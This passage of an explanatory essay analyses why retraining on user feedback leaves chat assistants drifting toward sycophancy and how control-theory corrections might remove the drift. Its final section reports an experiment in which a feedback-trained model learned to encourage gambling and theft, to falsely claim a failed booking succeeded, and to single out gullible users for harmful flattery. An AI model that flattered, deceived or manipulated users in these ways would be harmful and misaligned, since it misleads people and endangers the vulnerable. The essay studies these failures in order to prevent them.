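The number used for the push so far was chosen for convenience. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the theory of performative prediction to machine learning. The theory describes where repeated retraining leads when people react to the model. The paper's opening example is a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the defaults it helped to cause.

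Another of their examples, simplified here, shows what retraining does. Suppose a coin would land heads 70% of the time if nobody made a forecast, but each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 70% raises the true rate to 74%. Retraining on those results gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the true rate to 74.8%, and with further retraining both settle at 75%. The forecast then matches the data it produces, so retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

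A stable model is not necessarily the best one. The forecast with the lowest squared error here is about 83%, even though the coin would then land heads only about 77% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining also doesn't return the forecast to 70%, the rate of heads if the forecast had no influence. It stops where the model and people's reactions to it are consistent with each other, which may be far from what the developer wants. A retrained assistant's stability alone is therefore not evidence that it behaves as intended.

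The gap between the stable model and the best one can be large. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) analyze a case in which the model changes both the average and the spread of the data. When both effects are moderate (0.5 each in their notation), retraining settles on a model with twice the lowest achievable error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error has suitable curvature. Without those conditions, retraining can cycle forever. For example, if people always do the opposite of what a yes-or-no forecast predicts, each retraining reverses the forecast.

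More recent work suggests that the conditions often fail in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that doctors may treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can cause a sudden change in the data. They prove that a developer can still reach stability by choosing at random among several models. But their method assumes a simpler training problem than that of a language model, and it needs more releases for models with more parameters. They note that a large platform might release only a few dozen models a year.

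*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the model's influence on the data is too strong for the original guarantee to hold, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game. No one knows an efficient method for that problem. So it would be wrong to claim that every retraining loop settles at a fixed residual, though a loop that never settles hasn't returned to its target either.

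### Retraining toward what users reliably like

Strong influence need not hide what people would have liked anyway. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Hardt assumes that the average watch time is

αf* + β × current prediction

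where f* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video. The number α is the strength of that signal and β is the strength of the model's own influence. (This β has nothing to do with the anchor penalty.) The platform fits its next model to the resulting data, with a penalty δ on large predictions, a form of what statisticians call regularization. The best fit is then

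next prediction = (αf* + β × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

Setting the next prediction equal to the current one gives the level at which retraining settles:

αf* ÷ (1 + δ − β)

Retraining converges to this level from any starting point as long as β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Each round multiplies the starting model's influence by β/(1 + δ), so that influence shrinks, while the stable signal enters the data again.

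The penalty makes the predictions smaller but does not change their direction. It divides every video's prediction by the same number, so a video with twice the stable signal of another still has a final prediction twice as high. A larger δ lowers both predictions but does not change their order.

Hardt presents this as good news because, if a click is 90% the result of display ranking and 10% the result of an item's quality, retraining eventually ranks items by quality. But the algebra allows f* to be anything that people reliably reward. If users have a stable liking for agreement, the same argument implies that retraining will keep recovering that preference. Hardt does not make this claim about sycophancy, which is an inference from the result.

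Suppose a reward model predicts users' approval, and users, apart from the model's influence, approve of an agreeing answer by one unit more than a correction. Let the weight on this stable preference be α = 0.1 and the weight on the model's own influence be β = 0.9. The predicted gap between the two answers follows the same rule as the predictions themselves. With no penalty, it settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1. A penalty of δ = 0.1 lowers it to 0.5 and δ = 0.9 lowers it to 0.1, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

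Suppose the developer relabels the data so thoroughly that the reward model predicts the opposite preference, a gap of −1, and then returns to ordinary retraining with δ = 0.1. The gap is about −0.73 after one round and −0.05 after five. It becomes positive again in the sixth round and then climbs toward 0.5, the level it would have reached without the relabeling.

This is the retraining-loop equation written with different symbols, where s is the predicted gap. The push d is α/(1 + δ), or about 0.09, and the pull-back a is 1 − β/(1 + δ), or about 0.18. Their ratio d/a is again 0.5. Raising δ therefore helps by both weakening the push and strengthening the pull-back.

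The benefit of a smaller gap depends on how the developer uses the scores. A system that picks the answer with the highest score will choose agreement whether the gap is 1 or 0.1. If the developer instead trains an assistant against the scores and keeps it near an anchor, a gap of 0.1 has much less effect than a gap of 1. But the penalty also shrinks the advantage of accurate or well-written answers by the same factor. A developer who compensates by training harder or scaling the scores back up also restores the advantage of agreement. Hardt proves that if a platform rescales its predictions to a fixed overall size after every round, they still converge to the direction of the stable signal, however strongly the model reinforces itself.

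The inference has two weak points besides the step from a reward model to an assistant. One is that β may differ between kinds of answers, so the final ranking can differ from the ranking by stable signal. For example, if the stable part of users' approval is 0.10 for agreement and 0.08 for correction, but β is 0.9 for agreement and 0.95 for correction, then with δ = 0.1, agreement settles at 0.50 and correction at 0.53.

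Users' tastes may also change. Hardt shows that if the signal and the feedback both settle over time, retraining converges to a level set by their final values, and that a signal that varies in a regular cycle can produce a cycle in the model. If users' liking for agreement faded for good, the residual would disappear. If they only reacted against a model that had become too flattering, β would be negative, which would lower the final level but leave it above zero.

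### Noise and repeated errors

Retraining also uses limited data, which might seem to add a residual of its own. Kabra and Patel study a simple case in which each round fits the model to the average of N new observations, and a share μ of any change in the model carries over into the next round's data. With one parameter and observations that vary by σ, the average squared distance from the stable model settles at

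σ² ÷ (N(1 − μ²))

If σ = 1, μ = 0.5 and N = 100, the typical distance stays at about 0.12 no matter how many rounds follow. With 10,000 observations per round, it is about 0.012.

This residual is real, but it is a poor argument for lasting sycophancy because the errors average out to zero. Noise makes the assistant a little too flattering in some releases and a little too blunt in others. The residual matters most where feedback is scarce. At the rate Han and colleagues found in Meta's assistant, a million messages yield about 1,000 heart reactions, and far fewer on any one topic. Kabra and Patel also prove that the error vanishes if the developer collects more observations each round or penalizes movement away from the last model more and more strongly. The growing penalty makes each round change the model less than the one before, which is a drawback for a company that wants to keep improving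 its product.

Errors that always point the same way are more serious. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, study several systems that retrain on data they jointly influence, with a single system as a special case. Suppose that perfect retraining would shrink the distance from equilibrium to at most a fraction r of its previous value each round, and that actual retraining misses the perfect result by at most η. Then the distance is eventually no more than

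η ÷ (1 − r)

If the developer's target is the equilibrium and each round of user feedback counts as an error of 1, the limit is 2 when r = 0.5. This is the uncorrected level d/a from the basic example, and feedback that always pushes toward flattery reaches it exactly.

The theorem gives only a maximum, however, and errors in different directions can partly cancel. Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove that if the errors shrink to zero, so does the distance from equilibrium. The result therefore supports a lasting residual only if something keeps producing the error. They add that a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model can make an unstable loop stable but generally changes where it settles, so the penalty can stop drift from growing without bringing the system to its target.

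### What the argument needs

The formulas assume a constant push, but a residual remains as long as the push is positive when the assistant is on target. If the push falls by 0.25 for every point of excess, as in the earlier example of users who tire of flattery, proportional correction with K = 1 and a = 0.5 leaves a residual of 0.57 instead of 0.67.

The push is probably positive on some topics and not on others, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favored agreement on only a minority of factual prompts. A developer can also make the push smaller. In these formulas, every residual caused by a steady push is proportional to d, so halving the influence of user feedback would halve the residual. Removing that influence would eventually remove the residual, provided something still pulled the model back.

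The argument also depends on the correction not building up. Suppose the team in the first example adds a constant correction of one point per round, regardless of the latest test result, so that u = Ks + 1. The residual becomes (d − 1)/(a + K), which is zero when the push, d, is 1. Control engineers call this constant a bias. *PID Control* describes setting it by hand so that the error is zero at one operating point, and the fixed penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive for agreeing answers works similarly. If the push later rose to 1.5, the old setting would leave a residual of 0.33 until someone changed it.

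Integral correction makes that adjustment automatically by adding up past errors, and the formula d/(a + K) does not apply to it. Whether a correction is integral may depend simply on whether a team keeps its earlier corrective examples. In the first example, the team replaced them after every round. If it had kept them, the correction would have continued after the test found no problem.

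## The view that well-designed correction removes the drift

A correction that weakens as the drift shrinks leaves some of the drift in place, but a developer can choose one that doesn't weaken. On this view, lasting sycophancy in a retrained assistant is a design fault of a kind engineers have known how to fix for about a century.

### Steering instead of aiming

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the general case for this view in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, but the argument also covers models that keep learning after release.

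Millidge argues that developers don't have to give an AI exactly the right values at the start, because they can correct small mistakes that would otherwise grow as the system changes. Even a rocket launched toward Mars at precisely the right angle would end up millions of kilometers off course if nobody steered it, because of turbulence and small variations in thrust. Missions succeed because engineers keep measuring the spacecraft's course and correcting it. Similarly, the developer of a chat assistant doesn't need a training recipe that never produces flattery, but does have to detect flattery and push back against it in every round.

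Feedback control also works without a good model of the system. A thermostat can hold a room at a steady temperature without calculating how heat moves through it. Near the target, a rough linear approximation is often enough, and successful control keeps the system near the target. This matters for retraining because no developer can predict exactly how a million thumbs-up ratings will change a large network. User feedback that always favors agreement is a systematic error. Millidge adds that the integral term in a controller deals with such errors, which would otherwise cause a persistent deviation.

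The argument requires the developer to have a target, tests that cover the ways the model could go wrong, and interventions that reliably move it in the intended direction, even if nobody knows exactly how far. The developer must also respond quickly relative to the drift. Millidge suggests pausing after each round of self-improvement to test and repair the model.

The post also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and commenters there disputed these conditions. One wrote that alignment has only a vague target and no reliable way to measure how close a model is to it. The commenter argued that feedback control doesn't help without such a measure, because "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them", and that developers who had one could train the weights toward the target and wouldn't need control theory. Another said that nobody knows the "physics"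 of self-improvement and that learning it is the hard part. A third doubted that AI systems change smoothly enough for the usual methods. A fourth thought Millidge had misread the pessimists, who expect the first such AI to have the wrong goals already and to resist correction once it is capable enough.

Millidge already concedes much of this, listing the target and the sensors among the unanswered questions and expecting that full observation of a model will require significant advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The post's argument is stronger on the need for an exact model, at least for a system that starts near its target and changes gradually.

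The objections are weaker against correcting sycophancy than against controlling a self-improving AI. Developers can fairly easily specify that an assistant shouldn't endorse a false claim because the user believes it, and researchers have tests for this. The tests still need to be accurate, since one that always underestimates sycophancy by 0.5 points would lead the developer to hold the true excess at 0.5. Developers already do roughly the same thing as training the weights directly toward the target when they correct an assistant, but user feedback pushes the next release away again.

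### A correction that accumulates

Suppose the developer increases the correction whenever a release is above the target and reduces it only when a release is below:

u(next) = u + K × s

K now sets how much each point of excess adds to the next round's correction. The loop can settle only when the correction stops changing, which requires s = 0. The retraining-loop equation, s(next) = (1 − a)s + d − u, then gives u = d. So if the loop settles, the excess is zero for any constant push. The developer doesn't need to know the size of the push, because repeated testing and adjustment bring the correction to match it.

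The table follows the earlier example, with d = 1, a = 0.5 and an initial excess of 2. K is 0.2.

| Round | Correction applied | Excess afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.32 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 1.37 | −0.60 |
| 14 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The assistant reaches its target between the fourth and fifth rounds and then overshoots. By then the correction has grown to 1.32, more than the 1 point needed to cancel the push, and it starts to shrink only after a release has tested below the target. An assistant with a negative excess is too cold or contrary, and might withhold deserved praise or dispute things the user has right. The excess falls to its lowest point, −0.60, in the seventh round, and the next swing reaches only 0.18 above the target.

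The swings die out if K is between 0 and a. Combining the two equations shows why:

s(two rounds on) = (2 − a) × s(next) − (1 − a + K) × s

When the solution to this equation oscillates, each round multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 − a + K), so they shrink only if K is less than a. Here the factor is √0.7, or about 0.84. With K = 0.5 the swings would continue forever at the same size, and with a larger K they would grow. A developer could avoid overshoot by keeping K at or below a²/4, which is 0.0625, but the excess would then take ten rounds to fall below 0.5.

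If a company trains each release from the last with nothing to pull it back, a = 0 and no positive K is small enough to meet this condition. The usual solution is to add a proportional part, so that the total correction is P × s plus the accumulated amount. The proportional part adds to the pull-back, so K has to be less than a + P (as long as a + P is below 2). In the example, P = 0.5 gives an excess of 2, 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.28 and 0.2, with no overshoot. Proportional correction alone would leave an excess of 1 here, but the accumulated part gradually replaces it in cancelling the push.

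### Delay and windup

In the table, the test results for each release arrive too late to affect the next round, so the first correction is zero. If they arrived in time, the loop would be stable for any K below 3. A delay of one round lowers that limit to 0.5, and a delay of two rounds to about 0.28, so a developer with slower tests has to make weaker corrections to keep the loop stable.

A delay's effect depends on how many retraining rounds pass, not how many days. A two-week study of users takes half a round at a company that retrains monthly, but 67 rounds could pass at Cursor's fastest pace. Pausing, as Millidge suggests, solves this but slows releases. A controller can also respond to how fast the excess is changing, which engineers call derivative control, so that it starts easing off before the system reaches its target.

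Windup happens when the accumulated correction keeps growing after the applied correction has reached its limit. Suppose managers fear an unfriendly assistant and cap the correction at 0.8. With a push of 1, the excess settles at 0.4, and each round adds 0.08 to the accumulated total without affecting the model. After ten rounds at that level, the total is 1.6. If the company then gives user feedback less weight and the push drops to 0.5, a correction of 0.5 would be enough, but the correction stays at its cap for another ten rounds while the total falls, and the excess drops to about −0.6. If the developer had stopped adding to the total at the cap, the correction would have begun to fall after two rounds.

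The opposite can happen if the developer wants only to keep sycophancy below a limit. Every release below the limit subtracts from the total, which can sink far below zero. If the push later grows, the total must climb back before any correction begins. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a controller that avoids this by never letting the penalty fall below zero. Whenever the penalty reaches that floor, the controller moves the total back toward zero.

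### Penalties that rise until the model meets a limit

Machine-learning researchers already have a standard method that works this way. They give the model a reward to maximize and a limit on some cost, which could be a score on a sycophancy test. Training then maximizes

reward − λ × cost

while the penalty weight λ changes according to

λ(next) = λ + K × (measured cost − limit)

and never goes below zero. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. The penalty keeps rising while the model exceeds the limit and stops changing when the model exactly meets it. The penalty of Shapira and colleagues, which cancels the reward gap in favor of agreement, is also a Lagrange multiplier, but they calculate it from the reward model where this method finds it by trial.

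Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this rule as integral control and found the weakness the theory predicts. They trained simulated robots that earned rewards for reaching goals and incurred costs for touching hazards. In most environments, the standard rule made the cost oscillate or overshoot its limit and settle slowly. Adding a proportional term damped most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high, and a derivative term could prevent the overshoot. They kept the integral term, which was still needed to eliminate steady violations.

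A higher K also calmed the oscillations, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. This seems to conflict with the simple loop, where a higher K makes the oscillations worse. Delay probably explains the difference, since Stooke and colleagues measure the cost immediately before they set each penalty. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the penalty lags behind the model's behavior and is first too weak, then far too strong, so the system alternates between breaking the limit and being too cautious.

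The extra terms don't always help. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the method with all three terms and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the additional terms bring more settings to tune. Both points concern refinements to integral correction, so they aren't evidence against accumulating the penalty itself.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, apply the method to language models in a setting much like the sycophancy problem. They train a model to satisfy the user as well as possible while following the developer's standing instructions. A language-model judge scores usefulness to the user and compliance with the instructions separately, and λ rises whenever average compliance falls below a threshold. In half the examples, the user's request conflicts with the instructions. The method improved both compliance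 and usefulness in tests on five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues write that λ decays to zero once the model meets the threshold. But under steady pressure from users, λ couldn't stay at zero, because compliance would drop and λ would rise again. It would settle at a level just high enough to keep the model within the threshold.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reports an experiment in which training met such a limit almost exactly. The system chose between two candidate answers to each prompt and had to reach a minimum average score for helpfulness. The starting policy missed the minimum by 0.2394. After training, the shortfall was 0.0006 on the training data and zero on about 7,000 test prompts. The scores came from learned reward models, so the result shows that the method can satisfy its own measure, but not that people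 would agree with the scores.

A fixed penalty is simpler but has a weaker guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies one only when the average cost exceeds the limit, and proves that the violation stays within a bound, which need not be zero. An adjustable penalty can also fail in practice. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an earlier method that kept λ between −1 and 1 by passing it through an S-shaped function. The function slowed λ's adjustment so much that λ stayed high too long after the model had met the limit, so the researchers replaced the function with a simple cap.

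These methods usually adjust λ many times within a single training run, while drift develops over many releases. If each run is long enough for λ to settle, the developer can start λ from zero every time. If runs stop before then, the developer should carry λ over from the last release, or every model will be released with the correction unfinished. *Safe RLHF* (2023) repeated constrained training to produce three models, Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3, but three rounds are too few to show whether a slow drift would return.

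### Tests inside language models

A comparison by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *EntroPIC* comes closest to testing how proportional and integral correction differ in language-model training. They controlled entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy, and a model with too little of it stops exploring new solutions. This downward push on entropy is persistent, much like the push toward flattery.

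The researchers changed the weights given to good and bad answers according to how far entropy was from its target. They proved that proportional control leaves a steady-state error when the training answers come from an older version of the model, and that adding an integral term removes it. In their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, only the combined controller held entropy at the target under these conditions. The model averaged 54.7% on mathematics tests, compared with 52.2% under proportional control and 49.3% with no entropy control.

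When the model trained on its own fresh answers, proportional control was enough. User feedback resembles the harder case, because people react to a model that the company has already released. But entropy is much easier to control than sycophancy, because a computer can calculate entropy directly from the model's probabilities. The experiment therefore supports the theory of integral correction, but it does not show that a developer could measure sycophancy well enough to apply that correction.

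Nguyen, Pham and colleagues found the same distinction in a method that involves no retraining (*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, 2026). Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. In activation steering, researchers compare the average activations for two kinds of text, such as toxic and harmless, and use the difference to shift the model's activations while it writes.

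Nguyen and colleagues treat a network's layers as time steps and the remaining difference as the error. Several common steering methods apply a correction proportional to that error, so they can leave some of it uncorrected. In an untrained network with 150 layers, the error under proportional steering leveled off above zero. Adding an integral term brought the error close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding a derivative term reduced the overshoot.

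They then used all three terms to make two models less toxic. The table compares the result with Mean-AcT, the proportional method they extended, by the percentage of outputs that an automatic classifier judged toxic.

| Model | No steering | Mean-AcT | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |

Proportional steering alone removed about four-fifths of the toxicity. The full controller reduced it further by no more than about one standard deviation across ten runs, though ratings by a language model also showed less toxicity with the full controller. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama, about as much as under Mean-AcT.

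Toxicity didn't fall to zero, and there are two reasons not to expect it to. The controller reduces a difference in average activations, which is only a proxy for toxic language. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the integral term cancels only the part of a disturbance that the steering can affect. Similarly, a penalty on praise could cancel pressure toward praise but not toward behaviors the penalty doesn't affect.

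### Launch limits and removing the push

A company could get much of the benefit without a formal controller by adopting a standing launch limit, a rule against releasing any model that scores above a certain level of sycophancy. A model that fails goes back for more correction, and if the company keeps each earlier correction when adding the next, the correction accumulates over several attempts. This is integral correction on a faster schedule, and users never see the failed versions. The excess in released models then can't be higher than the limit, however strong the push. But it may stay just below the limit indefinitely, because the rule doesn't require the company to correct a model that passes.

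The developer can also stop training on user feedback. If that training is the only thing that rewards flattery, stopping it removes the push (d = 0), and no ongoing correction is necessary. With a = 0.5, an excess of 2 would then fall to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 over three rounds. With a = 0, it would stay at 2 until someone corrected it, but one complete correction would be enough. The developer would lose any useful information in the feedback, such as complaints about false answers.

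Less drastic changes to the reward can weaken the pressure toward drift. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al.) uses Lagrange multipliers to set the weights of several reward models so that training doesn't push any model's score past the point where it is useful. Such a limit might have prevented the effusive goodbyes in Meta's experiment with heart reactions.

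Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into separate terms. They argue that a single score does not distinguish between two faults: giving up a correct answer under social pressure and ignoring the evidence provided. Training with separate terms reduced sycophancy on all their measures in five base models. On one type of test, in which the prompt suggests an answer in advance, sycophancy fell by up to 17 points, although the training included no pressure of that form. A company could build its own reward this way, but adding raw thumbs-up ratings afterward might restore some of the push toward sycophancy.

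### A correction that never ends

A correction that has brought the excess to zero must stay in place as long as the push continues. In the example, the developer has to keep removing one point per round, or the excess will climb back toward its uncorrected level of 2. This can look like wasted effort when the assistant is on target in every test, especially if the correction makes training more expensive or answers less pleasant.

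A company could also lose the accumulated correction by accident. It may exist only as a penalty weight or a set of corrective examples. An engineer who restarts from a clean base model without these removes the correction along with the old drift.

Integral correction also falls behind if the push keeps growing, perhaps because users become accustomed to warmer answers or the company gives their reactions more weight each time. Suppose d increases by v per round. To hold the excess steady, the correction must also increase by v, but it grows by only K × s. The excess therefore settles at

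s = v/K

With v = 0.05 and K = 0.2, the residual is 0.25. Proportional correction with a strength of 1 and a = 0.5 does worse, because the excess rises indefinitely by about 0.033 per round, which adds up to 2 points over five years of monthly retraining.

A larger K would reduce the residual, but with purely integral correction and the one-round delay, K must stay below a, so the residual is always more than v/a, which is 0.1 here. Adding a proportional part allows a larger K and so a smaller residual. If the growth is regular, the developer can instead add 0.05 to the correction every round without waiting for the test, which brings the residual back to zero until the growth speeds up.

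## The view that the drift moves or grows

Integral correction falls behind when the push keeps growing. According to the third view, the push can be expected to grow because the assistant changes the users who supply it. There are also many ways to earn a good reaction, so a model that loses the reward for one kind of flattery may learn another. If this is right, the word "residual" is too optimistic, because it suggests a fixed amount of a known behavior. The developer may instead face an amount that keeps rising, or a behavior that nobody is testing for.

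### Users who get used to agreement

The retraining-loop equation needs a second variable for this. Let p be the taste for agreement that users have acquired from the assistant, on top of whatever taste they had before. In each round, exposure to the excess adds hs to this taste, and a share r of it fades. The taste in turn adds gp to the push:

s(next) = (1 − a)s + d + gp − u

p(next) = (1 − r)p + hs

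With no correction, p settles at hs/r, where fading removes as much taste as exposure adds. Putting this into the first equation gives

s = d/(a − gh/r)

Each point of excess eventually adds gh/r to the push by changing what people like, and this cancels part of the pull-back.

If d = 1 and a = 0.5 as before, with g = 0.4 and h = r = 0.5, the excess settles at 10, compared with 2 when tastes are fixed. Small changes in g change this level a lot, from 5 at g = 0.3 to 20 at g = 0.45. At g = 0.5, gh/r equals a, and the excess rises forever. All these values are illustrative, since nobody has measured g, h or r for a deployed assistant.

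In the last column of the table, the developer waits until the excess has settled at 10 and then resets the model completely. The users' taste is still 10, so the next round's push is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, compared with 1 if tastes were fixed.

| Round | Fixed tastes | Adapting tastes | Adapting tastes, after a full reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 5.75 |
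| 4 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 5.98 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 5.06 | 7.39 |
| 24 | 2.00 | 7.42 | 8.64 |

The first two columns are almost the same for three rounds, so a developer could easily mistake a loop heading toward 10 for one heading toward 2. The increases are more informative than the levels. With fixed tastes, each increase is half the one before, while with adapting tastes, the third increase is 90% of the second. Hardt proves that in a simpler loop, three consecutive models are enough to calculate how strongly a model influences its own data, even if retraining never settles. The calculation fails if users are also changing for other reasons, and it would need more accurate scores than a sycophancy test is likely to give.

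Hardt's model has a similar breaking point, but a large enough penalty on predictions removes it. A stronger pull-back has the same effect in the loop here. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the settled excess from 10 to 2.

### Whether tastes shift

Cheng and colleagues found that people say they are more likely to return to a sycophantic model, but the participants had seen only one reply or one conversation. That is evidence about the original push, d. Evidence about h has to come from people who use an assistant repeatedly, and two randomized trials have followed such people for several weeks.

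*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants in four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 sessions. The chatbot affirmed one group's views, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third's, while the fourth group used no chatbot. People felt more understood by the affirming chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference widened over the three weeks, although neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. People also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the affirming chatbot as from friends and family. That shift came early and then persisted, which looks more like a single step than steady growth. Ratings of mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly.

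In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles briefly, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were new to the chatbots, so this result also measures the preferences they already had. The trial didn't test whether three weeks of affirmation made people want an even more agreeable assistant, the effect that h stands for.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. About 2,000 British adults each talked with a version of Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used activation steering to make some versions seek a relationship with the user, through warmth, humor and talk about themselves, and to make others avoid one. Relationship-seeking differs from sycophancy, though users may reward both for similar reasons.

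In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage was 4 points. But people's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the month, people who had used these versions also reported a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by about 6 points. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues describe this as liking the experience less while wanting it more.

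So the sign of h may depend on which signal the developer trains on. If the signal is a rating after each conversation, users may tire of warmth, and h could be negative. With h = −0.5 and the other values unchanged, the excess settles at about 1.1, compared with 2 when tastes are fixed. If the signal is return visits or time spent, the same users could strengthen the push. The feeling of being understood also grew in the first trial but declined in the second, fastest with the relationship-seeking versions. Perhaps users tire of affirmation more slowly than of friendliness, but the trials differ in too many ways to tell.

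Tastes may also have a ceiling. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked moderate relationship-seeking most and the strongest version less, which would weaken the push at high levels of excess. h probably also varies by topic. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which also proposes treating preferences as variables in a control problem, reviews psychological research on how choosing something makes people value it more. This effect is most common when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Someone with firm views about how an editor should treat a manuscript may therefore be less affected than someone asking for advice about a breakup for the first time.

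### Training that rewards changing the users

In the equations, the change in taste is a side effect of exposure. Training could also favor models that cause such a change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender meant to predict what people will click. It can improve by predicting better or by making users more predictable, and its accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

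In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, so a worse guess now leads to smaller errors later. Learners almost never adopted this strategy under ordinary training, which scores each guess by its immediate error. They often did under population-based training when the population was large. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, so it rewards a learner for being in an easy situation, including one that the learner's own earlier guesses created.

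The researchers then simulated a news service. Showing an article always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and the fit between readers and the top article affected how often they returned. Adding population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. Because the researchers built changeable interests into the simulation, this result is about training methods, not real readers. They also rotated the learners among copies of the environment so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. In the simple games, this nearly eliminated the learners' tendency to change the environment for their own benefit, but it didn't work well in the news service.

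Monthly retraining on thumbs-up ratings resembles the ordinary training in these tests, since each rating rewards an answer for the reaction it got, not for its effect on next month's tastes. Choosing between candidate releases may be closer to population-based training. A company that keeps whichever candidate has the best usage figures selects for anything that raised usage, which could include a change in users' habits. Habits have little time to change in a trial of a few days, so the risk would be greater in trials of several months. These are inferences from toy environments, as Krueger and colleagues trained no language models.

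Retraining can go wrong even when the AI system and its users want the same thing. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, analyzes a simplified model in which users adapt to the system, their prompts don't fully reveal what they want, and the developer retrains on the data that current use produces, without exploring alternatives. In every instance of the model, the loop has some chance of stabilizing at an outcome worse than the best one available. In some instances, it converges to an outcome worse than the one it started from.

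For example, if an assistant criticizes business plans poorly, users may stop asking it to. The company then collects no data that could improve the criticism, so users' low opinion of it remains justified. Measuring flattery better wouldn't help much, because the missing data are about the quality of criticism. However, the theorem doesn't establish how likely such an outcome is, and a loop can be stuck at a poor outcome without any sycophancy. The theorem is better evidence that retraining can fail to recover than that drift will grow.

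### Correction that redirects the behavior

The second part of the argument concerns the model, not the users. The main experiment is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, over repeated rounds of feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model answered users in thousands of invented situations, and a second language model rated the answers from the user's point of view. Training then made answers like those in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and answers like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth less likely. The next round started from the resulting model.

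| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drinking, gambling or theft |
| Booking assistant with a failing tool | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky step | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
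| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one case the model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was "more like a temporary loan".

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful support. The researchers then cut that share to 2% and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to encourage harm among the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. It identified the 2% from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the model learned to target users who rewarded harm just as well when the only clue was whether the user liked red or blue. When both kinds of user began with identical messages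 and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75% of the users who rewarded harm and 20% of the others.

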